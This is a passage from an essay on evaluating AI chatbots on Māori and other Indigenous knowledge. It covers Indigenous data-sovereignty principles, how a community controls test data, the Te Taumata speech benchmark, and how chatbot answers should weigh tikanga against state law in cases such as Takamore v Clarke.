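CARE responds to FAIR, an earlier set of principles that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that FAIR concentrates on making data easier to share "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". An evaluator could satisfy FAIR by putting the burial questions on a public website with excellent documentation, even if nobody in the hapū knew. The Alliance presents CARE as a complement to FAIR, so a dataset can follow both.

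First Nations in Canada had developed their own principles, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), two decades earlier, out of work on a national health survey. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It controls research about itself from design to results, and it can access its data no matter who holds it. Possession means physical custody, and this is OCAP's most practical addition to CARE. A First Nation that keeps the test questions on its own server doesn't have to rely on an evaluator's promise. Inuit and Métis have their own approaches, so an evaluator can't apply OCAP to every Indigenous question in a Canadian test.

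Māori data experts wrote the Māori Data Governance Model for New Zealand's public service, under an agreement between iwi leaders and the national statistics agency. It has eight pillars: workforce, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and repatriation, use and reuse, quality, and classification. Repatriation means returning data to the people with rights over it. Kukutai and colleagues specify actions for each pillar so that an agency can assess its progress. They also call for investment in a Māori data system outside government. A private evaluator would have to adapt the model, since its instructions are for public agencies.

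In Australia, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective Maiam nayri Wingara set out five principles in 2018. Under them, Indigenous peoples have a right to control the whole data system, from creating data to running the infrastructure. They also have a right to data that is broken down by community and shown in context, is relevant to governing themselves, comes from institutions accountable to them, and protects their individual and collective interests. The requirement to break data down by community is the most awkward for evaluators, because a single score for "Aboriginal values" would violate it. But a score for a very small community might reveal how particular people answered, so evaluators have to balance this requirement against the principle on protection.

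The Australian government's 2024 Framework for the Governance of Indigenous Data directs federal agencies to work in partnership with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, build skills in handling data, let people know what data the agencies hold, and make the data system more inclusive. This gives people more influence over data that the government continues to hold, which is considerably less than the control Maiam nayri Wingara claims. The framework doesn't cover private companies.

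*CARE Directs Us Home*, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2025, gives a people's own data rules priority over CARE, which it treats as a minimum standard. The Alliance's reason is that local rules make clear which rights-holders an outsider is accountable to. Peoples without such rules can use CARE as a starting point for writing them. For the burial questions, the evaluator would therefore ask for the hapū's own rules first. A test covering three peoples may need three different storage agreements.

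### From collection to deletion

Nobody wrote these principles with AI test questions in mind. The table adapts them to the burial questions.

| Stage | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Collection | Agree on the purpose first, and record no more than the test needs |
| Storage | Keep the file with the hapū, or somewhere the hapū has chosen and can inspect |
| Access | Let the hapū decide who sees which questions, and keep a log of who has opened them |
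| Publication | Show the hapū the results first, and print only the questions it has released |
| Reuse | Ask again before any new use, including training a model |
| Deletion | Return the originals, then delete the other copies, including backups |

Storage is difficult because data kept in one country can also be subject to another country's laws. The New Zealand Government warns public agencies that data can come under the laws of any country where a provider stores, processes or sends it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, also lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold on servers abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Auckland, an American court may therefore be able to order it to hand over files stored there.

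Reuse matters especially for tests, because a developer can also use 40 questions with an answer key as 40 training examples. Training on them would ruin the test and go beyond the use the hapū agreed to, though it may improve the model's answers about burial, which some hapū might welcome. The agreement should mention training explicitly rather than rely on a general phrase such as "research purposes".

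An evaluator who has deleted the test questions can't defend an old score. A partial solution is to publish a hash of the question file before the test, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the hapū keeps a copy, anyone it later allows to see the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the questions. If the hapū wants every copy destroyed, the evaluator should keep the score, mark it as no longer checkable and stop using it in comparisons.

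### From data to algorithms

A people can control a dataset and still have no say over what a developer does with the results. In *Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023) try to address this by treating an algorithm as a use of data, and conclude that Māori authority over data should extend to algorithms. Under their definition, algorithms are subject to Māori laws and governance if they use Māori data, or are applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights and interests.

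Their "algorithmic system" includes the code, the motives behind it, its funders and designers, the data that goes in, the results that come out, and the decisions people make from those results. An evaluation fits this description as well as a chatbot does, because someone chooses what to measure, questions go in, a score comes out, and a company or a hospital uses the score to make a decision. The hapū could therefore claim a say in how others interpret a score, such as whether 75% is good enough for a chatbot that advises bereaved families.

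Brown and colleagues take the six established principles of Māori data sovereignty and give each three parts. These are the parts that matter most for a test:

| Principle | Part that bears on a test | Meaning for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Control and jurisdiction | Māori control the design and the reading of results, and inputs and outputs stay in New Zealand whenever possible |
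| Whakapapa (relationships) | Transparency | People can find out who paid for the test, why, and where its data came from |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Redress | Māori can challenge a result, and the means of doing so exist from the start |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Consent | The community consents to both the development and the use of the system |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Restrictions | Māori decide which inputs and outputs are tapu (restricted) or noa (open) |

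The sixth principle, kotahitanga, concerns collective benefit. Redress was one of the parts added, because the older data principles gave people no way to contest an algorithm's decision about them.

The consent requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Brown and colleagues want developers to get free, prior and informed consent from any Māori community an algorithm is applied to, but a chatbot with millions of users reaches every hapū in the country. No developer could ask them all, and if one hapū refused, the developer couldn't easily withdraw the service from its members alone, some of whom might want it. The requirement is much easier to apply to a system used on a known population, such as one a health agency uses to rank patients.

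They also propose a way to repair biased systems. An assessor first measures whether a system's results are biased against Māori. If they are, the assessor uses the principles to generate questions about each part of the system to find the cause, then measures again after the repair. Their earlier work used a fixed list of questions, which suited some algorithms but was much harder to use on others. They illustrate the new approach only on a generic system, so it isn't yet clear how many causes of bias it would find in a real one.

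Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi data organisation that published the Māori Data Governance Model in 2023, released an AI framework in October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework's safeguards include regular bias monitoring, clear accountability, transparent use of algorithms, and the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice or stereotyping emerges. Te Kāhui Raraunga also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, told West (*Data is power*, 2025) that the framework aligns with the 2023 model.

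A Māori health provider can use an evaluation to show that a chatbot stereotypes its patients, but the result has little practical force unless the provider can stop using the chatbot. A right to leave is of little use if the provider's records are stuck in the vendor's format or the contract has four years to run. The provider would do better to agree with the vendor beforehand on what counts as failure, such as inventing a ceremony more than once in 100 answers, and on how it gets its records back. The official *Maori data and AI guidance for business* on data.govt.nz also recommends an exit strategy in case an AI tool proves problematic. Leaving doesn't remove what the vendor's model has already learnt from the records, so the contract has to restrict training from the first day.

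### A benchmark that Māori built and kept

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its recordings, has made its own benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The benchmark measures how well software turns speech into text, not what values it has. But Te Hiku had to decide many of the same things as anyone writing a values test: whose usage is correct, which speakers matter most, and who may see the data.

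The team first examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test. FLEURS takes 2,009 sentences from FLoRes-101, a set of 3,001 Wikipedia sentences that professional translators put into 101 languages, and adds recordings of people reading them aloud. Te Hiku's experts assessed the Māori part as they would a language student's work and found it extremely poor:

- The text mentions Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.
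- For heavy traffic, the translator used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight.
- Many sentences follow English structure, with beginners' grammatical mistakes and misplaced macrons, the bars that mark long vowels.
- There seem to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly.
- Some speakers misread the text. One says *haehae* (to slash) where the sentence has *hiahia* (to want).

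Misreadings are particularly harmful in a test because software that correctly transcribes what the speaker said will lose marks. All these faults occurred despite the use of professional translators, so a company that hires professionals to translate a values questionnaire into Māori shouldn't assume the result is sound.

Te Hiku built its own benchmark, Te Taumata, mainly from its radio archive, which includes decades of interviews with elders. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert checked it. Where the audio was unclear, the two discussed it and agreed on a text. The most important part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930, who grew up speaking Māori at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learnt Māori later, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages.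 The benchmark contains about ten and a half hours of audio.

| | Te Taumata | Māori part of FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Each sentence in FLEURS occurs almost three times on average, so the dataset's figures represent less distinct text than they appear to. Te Taumata has many replies of one or two words, such as *āe* (yes), and people talk over each other, as they do in conversation.

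Duncan and colleagues score software by its word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the software gets wrong, $D$ the number it leaves out, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's own software improved from 27% to 10% on Te Taumata, or from about one error in every four words to one in ten. The model behind it has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thirteenth as many as the largest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech software.

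As Te Hiku's software got better on Native Sound, it got worse on FLEURS. A developer who trusted FLEURS would have rejected the versions that the community preferred. Duncan and colleagues suggest this happened because FLEURS contains no speech like that of the older native speakers. This is plausible, but Te Hiku also trained its software on recordings from its archive, so some of the improvement could come from the software adapting to the archive's sound and topics. An outsider can't separate the two explanations without access to the recordings.

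The improvement on Native Sound came with slightly worse results for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech. Te Hiku accepted this because restoring the older sound is the community's main aim. A company with many young customers might have made the opposite choice, and another iwi might also choose differently. The error rates don't determine which choice is right. Te Taumata is weighted towards the dialect of the far north, and most of the speech in its bilingual part comes from men because they do most of the speaking at the gatherings Te Hiku recorded. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge both biases and plan to add more dialects.

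Te Hiku doesn't let outsiders download its benchmark, Te Taumata. It says it made the benchmark primarily for its own language community and wants to protect that community's sovereignty, though people working on Māori speech recognition do contact the team to collaborate and share tools. NeurIPS still accepted the paper, and Te Hiku relied on the conference's rules, which say that a paper's reproducibility can rest on a clear description of how others could make something similar.

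### Closed tests and open science

Scientists usually want to repeat each other's tests, and they have a good argument for open test data here. Te Hiku could find the faults in FLEURS only because FLEURS is open. Outsiders cannot examine Te Taumata in the same way, and its makers will have made some mistakes, however expert they are. New Zealand's government also helped pay for the work, and many people think publicly funded data should be public.

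But the same openness lets mistakes spread. Duncan and colleagues complain that any group can copy the faulty FLEURS sentences and damage the language further. Mikaere rejects the idea that Māori data sovereignty is mainly about restriction. She told West that people get the most value from data when they know its context, and that Māori know the context of their own data best. The comparison between Te Taumata and FLEURS supports her view, at least for language.

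Closed tests have a technical advantage as well. If a test is on the internet, developers may train on it without intending to, and a model can then repeat the answers from memory. Suppose a model can really answer a share $p$ of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of them, regardless of difficulty. Its score will be

$$c + (1 - c)\,p$$

A model that can answer 60% of new questions will score 80% on a test if it has memorised half of it. If the test covers burial customs, a developer might conclude from that score that the model is ready for use with bereaved families, even though it would still get two in five new questions wrong.

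Evaluators whose tests contain no Indigenous material also keep their questions secret for this reason. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is mostly private. But in January 2025 mathematicians learnt that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Although Epoch had held some problems back, OpenAI had given only a verbal promise not to train on the rest. The company with the most to gain from a high score may therefore have access to a private test. An evaluator who takes a developer's money should tell the hapū what the developer will see.

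Four ways of sharing a test are worth comparing.

| Arrangement | Who reads the questions | Can outsiders check a score? | Risk of leaking into training data | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Yes | High | Almost none |
| Licence | People who accept the terms | Yes, with a licence | Moderate | The community can refuse new users and sue those who break the terms |
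| Community-run testing | The community's own testers | Partly, by asking for another run | Low if the model runs on the community's machines | Strong |
| Results only | As few people as possible | No | Same as for community-run testing | Strong |

Open release suits test data about norms that a people already teaches to everyone, such as how to greet visitors, while a licence suits sharing with researchers the community knows. Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License treats Te Hiku as the guardian of material rather than its owner, and is meant to ensure that the benefits return to the people the material came from. Any licence is hard to enforce, because the community has to notice a breach, prove it and pay a lawyer, possibly in another country.

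For the burial questions, community-run testing is probably best. The hapū, or a Māori data organisation it trusts, would test each chatbot and publish the scores with a full description of the method. It could also release a few sample questions, so readers can judge their quality, and invite a second team from another iwi to repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. These checks would catch many mistakes, though they wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants open science. Publishing only the results requires much more trust from readers, and should be a last resort for material that the community can't describe even in outline.

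Running tests takes money and skilled staff, which many hapū don't have. Te Hiku had a data science team, a large archive and government funding. Smaller communities could share a testing service.

### Where control runs out

Like the AIATSIS research code, most of these principles bind a private evaluator only through a contract, a funder or a university. Copyright is of limited help because it protects the wording of a question but not the custom behind it, so a developer could reword the questions.

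Governments have also been slow to act on their own promises. Under New Zealand's voluntary Algorithm Charter, public agencies commit to using algorithms fairly and with a Māori perspective. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a white paper by johnielb, found that in late 2025 no agency had published an assessment of its algorithms' impact, two years after the government provided a toolkit for doing so. A central register of AI systems is due by 2027. In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission called for Māori data sovereignty to be central to how New Zealand develops and governs AI (1News, *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI*, 2026), but the Commission can't compel the government to agree.

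Others already hold much of the data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wants CARE to apply to data collected earlier, and some communities are trying to get theirs back. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig says that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, are thinking about how to repatriate data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Repatriation gives them a copy and some control over future use, but it can't reliably remove what AI models have already learnt from other copies. A closed test can still show a community which parts of its knowledge the models repeat.

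The last problem is that testing can expose the questions even if the hapū keeps them on a locked computer. Many popular chatbots run only on their developers' servers, so the hapū has to send the developers its questions to test these chatbots. If it puts its 40 questions to ten of them five times each, it sends 2,000 messages to companies that may be overseas. Companies often promise in business contracts not to train on customers' messages, but the hapū has no way to check that they comply. An evaluator who uses another company's chatbot to grade the answers may also send that company the answer key.

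Having people grade the answers keeps the key private but takes their time. The hapū could also use only ten questions in each round and treat them as public afterwards, though this makes the scores much less precise. If the questions are like a random sample of all the questions the hapū might ask, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 40 questions and about 27 with ten.

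The safest option is to test only models the hapū can download and run itself. Te Hiku seems to have done this with its own benchmark, Te Taumata. Duncan and colleagues' charts include OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper for FLEURS, which was already public, but for Te Taumata they show only models Te Hiku could run on its own machines. For a test of chatbots, the same rule would leave out many of the systems people use. The hapū would have to decide, for each question, whether finding out what those systems tell its members is worth showing the question to the company that runs them.

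## Which answer counts as right when the orders conflict

One of the hapū's 40 burial questions might be who decides where to bury someone. The hapū's experts would answer that the wider bereaved family decides, and a lawyer would answer that the executor does. Each answer accurately describes a law, so an evaluator can mark it correct when the question specifies that law. But a bereaved user doesn't specify which law they mean, so the chatbot has to choose one or find a way to use both, and the evaluator needs a reason for giving that choice full marks.

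### Real and apparent conflicts

Some conflicts disappear once someone lists what each law allows. If $S$ is the set of actions that state law allows and $I$ is the set that Indigenous law allows, a person can obey both whenever the sets overlap:

$$S \cap I \neq \varnothing$$

State law and Indigenous law truly conflict only when no available action satisfies both. In Australia, for example, state law generally lets a newspaper print a dead man's name, while his family's custom may forbid it for a year. An editor who leaves the name out complies with both, so the conflict is only apparent.

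The widower in New Zealand can also comply with both legal orders, at least at first. State law lets him choose his wife's burial place but doesn't require a particular one, so he can talk with her relatives and adopt whatever they agree on. The orders conflict if the talks fail and he still wants a grave in the city. A chatbot that tells him only that the decision is his leaves out the easiest solution.

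Obeying both laws can mean giving up something important, though. Suppose a hunting permit covers only male caribou. A Dene hunter who regards killing the males as a serious wrong could obey both laws by staying at home, but would have no meat. A model that always recommends an option both laws allow would repeatedly advise people who live under two laws to give up things that either law alone would allow. An evaluator writing an item about an apparent conflict should therefore record who would have to give something up to obey both laws, and what they would lose.

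### Five rules for a model

For real conflicts, the simplest rule is to put state law first. Anyone can look up state law, a lawyer can confirm the answer, and a user who doesn't know the law may lose a court case or face arrest. The main problem with this rule is that the state is often a party to the dispute. A chatbot following it in 1991 would have told the Meriam people that nobody had owned their islands when the British arrived.

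Alternatively, the model could follow whichever law the user chooses, which is a form of steerable pluralism. If a Māori woman asks how her hapū would expect her to prepare for a funeral, the model should answer that question without bringing up burial statutes. The rule fails when the user's decision binds someone else. If an executor chose state law and the relatives chose tikanga, the model would encourage both sides.

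A model could also answer according to the law that has authority over the matter. An Indigenous people's own law decides who may carry a hereditary chief's name, and the province sets the speed limit on the highway. This rule gives more weight to Indigenous authority than the others do, but the people in a real conflict usually disagree about which law has authority.

A model can avoid taking a side by presenting both laws. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework*, a draft method for testing models, includes a measure of whether a model can acknowledge several valid viewpoints and handle conflicts between them. The framework leaves developers and users to decide when a model should use this ability. But an answer that presents both laws is misleading if it doesn't mention that the police will enforce only one of them. It may also be little help to someone who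 has to act right away.

That person may need a referral to someone who can settle the matter. The same framework favours a model that admits the limits of its knowledge of local legal practices and suggests consulting local experts. Referral is the safest rule when the facts are in dispute and the stakes are high. It fails when no competent body exists, when that body can't act in time, or when that body is a party to the dispute. A model could also use referral to avoid every difficult question.

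### Takamore v Clarke

James Takamore, of Whakatōhea and Tūhoe descent, died in Christchurch in August 2007. He had lived there for twenty years with his partner, Denise Clarke, and their two children, and his will named her as executor. His mother, sister and other relatives travelled from Kutarere, in the Bay of Plenty, to take him home. Under the tikanga of his hapū, the wider bereaved family decides where to bury the person, with the partner and children taking part, and there is a strong preference for burial among the person's ancestors.

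The talks went on into the night and became heated. Takamore's son seemed to give way, but an uncle said the son was under pressure and the talks should continue in the morning. The next day Clarke seemed reluctant to return. The relatives took the body to Kutarere and buried it in the family burial ground before the police could serve a court order to stop them. Takamore left no burial instructions in his will. He had told workmates he would like to be buried in Christchurch, and his mother said he had told her he wanted to go home.

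In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Takamore v Clarke* (2012), all five judges dismissed the sister's appeal and held that Clarke could move the body. Three of them held that if the family can't agree, the executor has the right and the duty to decide. The executor should take account of the family's views and customs but doesn't have to consult them. Anyone who objects can go to the High Court, which assesses for itself whether the decision was appropriate.

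Chief Justice Elias and Justice William Young thought that the executor had no such right and that only a court could settle the matter once the family had failed to. Elias also rejected the view of some lower-court judges that the tikanga was inconsistent with the basic values of the common law. She wrote that claims based on it deserve great weight and may well succeed in another case.

The majority gave most weight to Takamore's choice to make his life in Christchurch with his partner and children. The same three judges accepted that the relatives had followed tikanga but held that they had no authority to take the body. By then the two orders did conflict, because tikanga supported an action that state law did not permit.

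Suppose Clarke and the relatives had each asked a chatbot for advice on the night the talks broke off, with today's law in force.

| Rule | Advice to Clarke | Advice to the relatives |
|---|---|---|
| State law first | You decide, as executor. Consider the family's views. They can challenge you in the High Court. | Clarke decides. Explain your tikanga to her, and go to the High Court if you object. |
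| The user's chosen law | If she chooses state law: the decision is yours. | If they choose tikanga: the bereaved family decides, and you can press for his return. |
| The law with authority | No answer until someone settles whether tikanga or state law governs the burial | The same |
| Both laws | You have the legal power. Under tikanga this is a family decision, and people may take your absence as agreement. | Tikanga supports his return. State law gives Clarke the power, and her son's agreement doesn't replace hers. |
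| Referral | Call a lawyer and someone who knows Tūhoe process tonight. A judge can act urgently. | Ask elders whom both sides trust to lead the talks, and get legal advice before you move him. |

Elias thought there may have been a serious cross-cultural misunderstanding. The relatives may have believed that the son had agreed, while Clarke and her children did not understand the process or the risk of seeming to withdraw from it. Advice based on state law would have been correct but would still have left Clarke exposed to that risk. She most needed to hear that she should go back in the morning or send someone to say she did not agree. The relatives most needed to know that the son's consent was not enough under state law. A chatbot would have had to know both laws to give both pieces of advice.

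The 2012 judgment didn't end the dispute. In August 2014, the NZ Herald reported, protesters blocked an attempt to exhume the body. In Waatea News' *Tikanga at stake in body battle* (2014), the Tūhoe elder Pou Temara said the hapū was standing up for its tikanga, which makes it responsible for its members after death. The two sides settled in June 2015. RNZ's *Legal case over James Takamore's burial resolved* (2015) reports that a High Court judge chaired the mediation, representatives of Tūhoe attended, and the outcome was not made public. An answer key based on the judgment would be right about who had the legal power, but a model that treated the judgment as the end of the dispute would give both families poor advice.

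### Forms of interaction between tikanga and state law

The Takamore judges used tikanga as one consideration in a test that the state's courts had designed and would apply. Other arrangements are possible, and the legal philosopher Roughan (2023) compares several ways tikanga and state law could interact in *Interlegality, interdependence and independence*. The paper is an appendix to He Poutama, a study of tikanga and state law published in September 2023 by New Zealand's Law Commission, an official law reform body.

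Under unilateral recognition, one legal order decides on its own terms how to treat the other. It may incorporate the other's norms, as Parliament does when it writes a tikanga concept into a statute. Or its judges may use conflict of laws, the techniques by which courts apply foreign law to cases with a foreign element. Roughan rejects incorporation by the state alone because it takes norms away from the people with authority over them, and rejects conflict of laws because it treats tikanga as foreign in its own country and lets the state's court decide when it applies.

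Mutual recognition, in which each order recognises the other as law, would make each depend on the other for its status. The weaker order would have more to lose if the stronger one withheld recognition, so the arrangement may be less fair than it sounds. It also provides no shared place to work out disagreements.

Roughan's own proposal is "interlegality", in which both orders recognise that they are related and build common rules and institutions for the matters they share. Tikanga would keep a core area where it operates independently. Around that core, the two orders would use three tools:

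- shared decisions, for example by a new court that combines the High Court with the Māori Appellate Court
- deference, where a court decides the case but gives decisive weight to tikanga experts
- referral, where a court sends the decision itself to a tikanga body.

Evaluators have much the same options. They can defer to the hapū's experts by asking them what tikanga requires and marking the chatbot accordingly, or they can refer the chatbot's answer to the hapū and accept the hapū's mark. For a real conflict, a lawyer and a tikanga expert could write the answer key together, which seems the best of the three because neither can reliably describe the other's law.

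Roughan also reports objections from opposite directions. One is that interlegality would be too uncertain to count as the rule of law. She concedes that it would probably involve trial and error, which is alarming for the people whose disputes would be used to test it, but replies that the common law already uses people's cases to create new rules. She is right about the common law, but that would be little comfort to a family waiting to bury someone. She expects negotiated principles to reduce the uncertainty over time.

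Some supporters of tikanga object that it doesn't need the state's recognition and that any shared institution would eventually absorb it. Roughan replies that tikanga would keep its independent core, and that tikanga institutions would help guard the boundary of that core. Her answer depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and she leaves their design to experts in both laws. Until they exist, a chatbot has to send people to the courts, mediators and elders they can reach.

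### One law for everyone

Many people object to the whole enterprise because they think everyone in a country should live under the same law, made by a parliament everyone can vote for, and that the state should treat people as individuals whatever their ancestry. On this view, a chatbot should put state law first for every user. The argument has force in Takamore, where relatives of Clarke's partner acted on Tūhoe tikanga against her wishes, although she was not Tūhoe and had no part in shaping it.

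Someone who moves to Quebec can become a voter there, but moving house doesn't make anyone a member of a hapū (a Māori kinship group). This difference weakens the common reply that Canada and Australia already have different laws in different provinces and states.

The better reply is that Indigenous authority is older than the state's and that most peoples never agreed to give it up. In the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs kept their tino rangatiratanga, or full authority, over their lands, villages and treasures, and the Queen promised Māori the rights of British subjects. On that reading, the Treaty promises both equal citizenship and continuing Māori authority. In Canada, many historic treaties can support this reply, though most of British Columbia has none. In Australia, the reply rests almost entirely on Indigenous authority being older than the state's.

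Roughan adds an argument from equality. Imposing one law means choosing it over another, so some people live under a law they recognise while others experience the same law as force. She argues that a majority may change what the law requires but can't fairly vote on whether a minority's law counts as law. She proposes "two laws for all" instead of a single law.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that changed circumstances can supersede a historical injustice. He thinks the lives of settlers' descendants and Indigenous people are now so interwoven that restoring the old sovereignty would be unjust. Roughan accepts that nobody can or should separate them, but replies that legal institutions can change without anyone having to move.

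Her reply makes a strong case for tikanga's authority over people who recognise it, but is less convincing for someone in Clarke's position. Still, "two laws for all" suggests that a fair chatbot would give everyone the same information about both laws. A model that told Clarke only about state law and her partner's sister only about tikanga would be sorting users by ancestry, and neither woman would have learned what the other was about to do.

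### Rights inside a community

Conflicts also arise between a community and its members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from decisions by the larger society, such as the sale of the group's land. Internal restrictions limit members' freedom, for instance to leave the group's religion. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support many external protections and oppose internal restrictions, though he is wary of letting a state impose liberal rules on an Indigenous people by force.

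In her 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", Susan Moller Okin objected that this test misses much of the control that women and girls face, because it happens informally and at home. She wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights. Her critics replied that she was too quick to blame minority cultures and to see the liberal state as the solution. Canada's Indian Act is a good example of the critics' point, because until 1985 it took legal status away from First Nations women who married men without status, but not from First Nations men who married women without status.

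In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Ayelet Shachar tried to avoid a choice between the community and the state. She proposed joint governance, in which neither controls a whole dispute. A community might decide whether a couple is married, while the state divides their property if they separate. Members who get no remedy from one authority can turn to the other on terms set in advance, so both authorities have a reason to treat them well.

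Decisions about a body can sometimes be divided in a similar way. Elias cites a 2008 English case, Burrows v HM Coroner for Preston, in which the judge let a boy's foster parents arrange his cremation and gave the ashes to his natural mother. A single state court made that decision, so it isn't an example of joint governance, but a chatbot could suggest a similar compromise. This would have helped the Takamore family less, because they disagreed about where the burial should take place. They might still have agreed to hold a tangi at Kutarere before a burial in Christchurch, or the reverse.

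Under Article 34 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a people may keep its own juridical system or customs, but only "in accordance with international human rights standards". An answer that defends forced marriage therefore can't rely on the Declaration. But a custom can conflict with a local statute and still meet those standards. The executor rule is not a human right, so a tikanga process doesn't breach the Declaration just because it gives the decision to someone other than the executor.

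If a user fears violence or coercion, a chatbot should always tell her what her legal rights are and where to get help, even if she asked only about custom. It shouldn't assume that her community's law permits the abuse, since that law may forbid it too.

Most conflicts with individual rights are less stark. The constitution of the Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation, a self-governing people in northern Yukon, requires council members to live on its land or move there within 14 days of their election. Cindy Dickson, a member of the First Nation who wanted to stand for council, lived about 800 kilometres away. She couldn't move because her son needed medical care that the community didn't have, according to iNFOnews' *Supreme Court upholds First Nation election requirement, rules that Charter applies*. She argued that the rule breached her right to equality under the Canadian Charter of Rights and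 Freedoms.

In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the First Nation's rule that councillors must live on its settlement land. Four of the seven judges held that the Charter applies to the First Nation and that the rule infringed the equality right of Dickson, one of its members, but that section 25 of the Charter protected the rule. Section 25 prevents individual Charter rights from reducing the rights of Indigenous peoples, and the majority held that it applies even when the 'individual' making the claim belongs to the people concerned. A fifth judge upheld the rule because he thought the Charter did not apply. The other two would have ruled for Dickson.

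JFK Law's *Supreme Court of Canada Upholds the Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation’s Election Residency* (2024) summarises the ruling as meaning that collective rights prevail where they conflict with an individual's Charter rights. The majority was more cautious and limited section 25 to cases where the conflict "is not hypothetical and cannot be avoided", as quoted in *Supreme Court upholds First Nation election requirement*. The judges also tied the protection to how the rule preserves "Indigenous difference", in this case an old practice of linking leaders to the land. A chatbot would therefore be wrong to tell a First Nation's council that it could now ignore the Charter.

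Dickson also shows the limits of Kymlicka's distinction. The residency rule restricts a member, but it also keeps a small people's government from gradually moving to a distant city. An evaluator who used his test to grade answers would have to decide whether the restriction or the protection matters more, and reasonable people could disagree.

### Whose law do the legal proposals assume?

Some researchers want AI systems to take more of their norms from law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey this work and describe three approaches: making systems comply with legal rules, using judges' methods of interpretation, and using legal concepts as a blueprint for trustworthy systems. Their main argument for drawing on law is its legitimacy. AI companies write most of the current rules for their models, often with little public input, while law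 in a democracy ideally comes from open and accountable institutions.

The paper mostly considers state law. A developer has to choose a jurisdiction, and the options the paper lists are all locations, such as where the system operates or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are. The paper suggests that a system could use live location data to help it choose. Location data would not have revealed the conflict in Takamore, because Christchurch and Kutarere are both in New Zealand. The system would have applied the executor rule in both places and treated tikanga only as something the executor should consider.

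The proposal's idea of legitimacy is broader than its list of locations. It describes legitimate law as coming from procedures that a political community recognises, and a hapū that debates its tikanga openly could fit that description. It also mentions international law, which could bring in Article 34. The proposal could therefore include Indigenous law, but a developer would have to add it deliberately.

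Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" that other methods can build on. When a conflict is only apparent, a system can obey state law and still respect tikanga. In a real conflict, state law prevails if it is the lower bound. This affects AI agents that act for people the most. An agent that obeyed New Zealand law would presumably refuse to book a hearse to Kutarere without Clarke's agreement, but a chatbot can explain tikanga to anyone without breaking the law.

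*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a method that depends less on choosing between the conflicting answers. It addresses the problem that people readily agree on words like "fairness" but disagree about what they mean. Each participant picks a principle, a language model generates concrete cases that apply it, and the participant marks the cases that match their understanding of it. Researchers then look for cases on which people agree even though they chose different principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements".

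For example, a Tūhoe elder and a family lawyer might agree that nobody should move a body while talks are adjourned. The elder might cite the proper conduct of a discussion, while the lawyer might cite the executor's rights. An evaluator could use that as the correct answer without ranking the two laws.

But Caputo's general rules come from "a democratic authority", and most of his examples are American. He acknowledges that disputes over higher rules and questions of structure and hierarchy would remain difficult. Whose law prevails is one of those questions. He also worries that a language model may generate mostly typical cases. If it does, a set of cases about "family" might contain very few hapū. It would be better to start with cases drawn from a people's own stories, as Friedland and Napoleon's students did.

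*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) develops the comparison between models and judges, focusing on common-law systems, where earlier decisions bind later courts. But a model that treated one hapū's answer as a precedent for the next would ignore the differences between the two hapū.

### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions tell models to comply with applicable laws. On disputed questions, models should describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its support. If tikanga has little support nationally, a model following this instruction could mention it only in a brief last sentence, even when the question is about a Tūhoe funeral.

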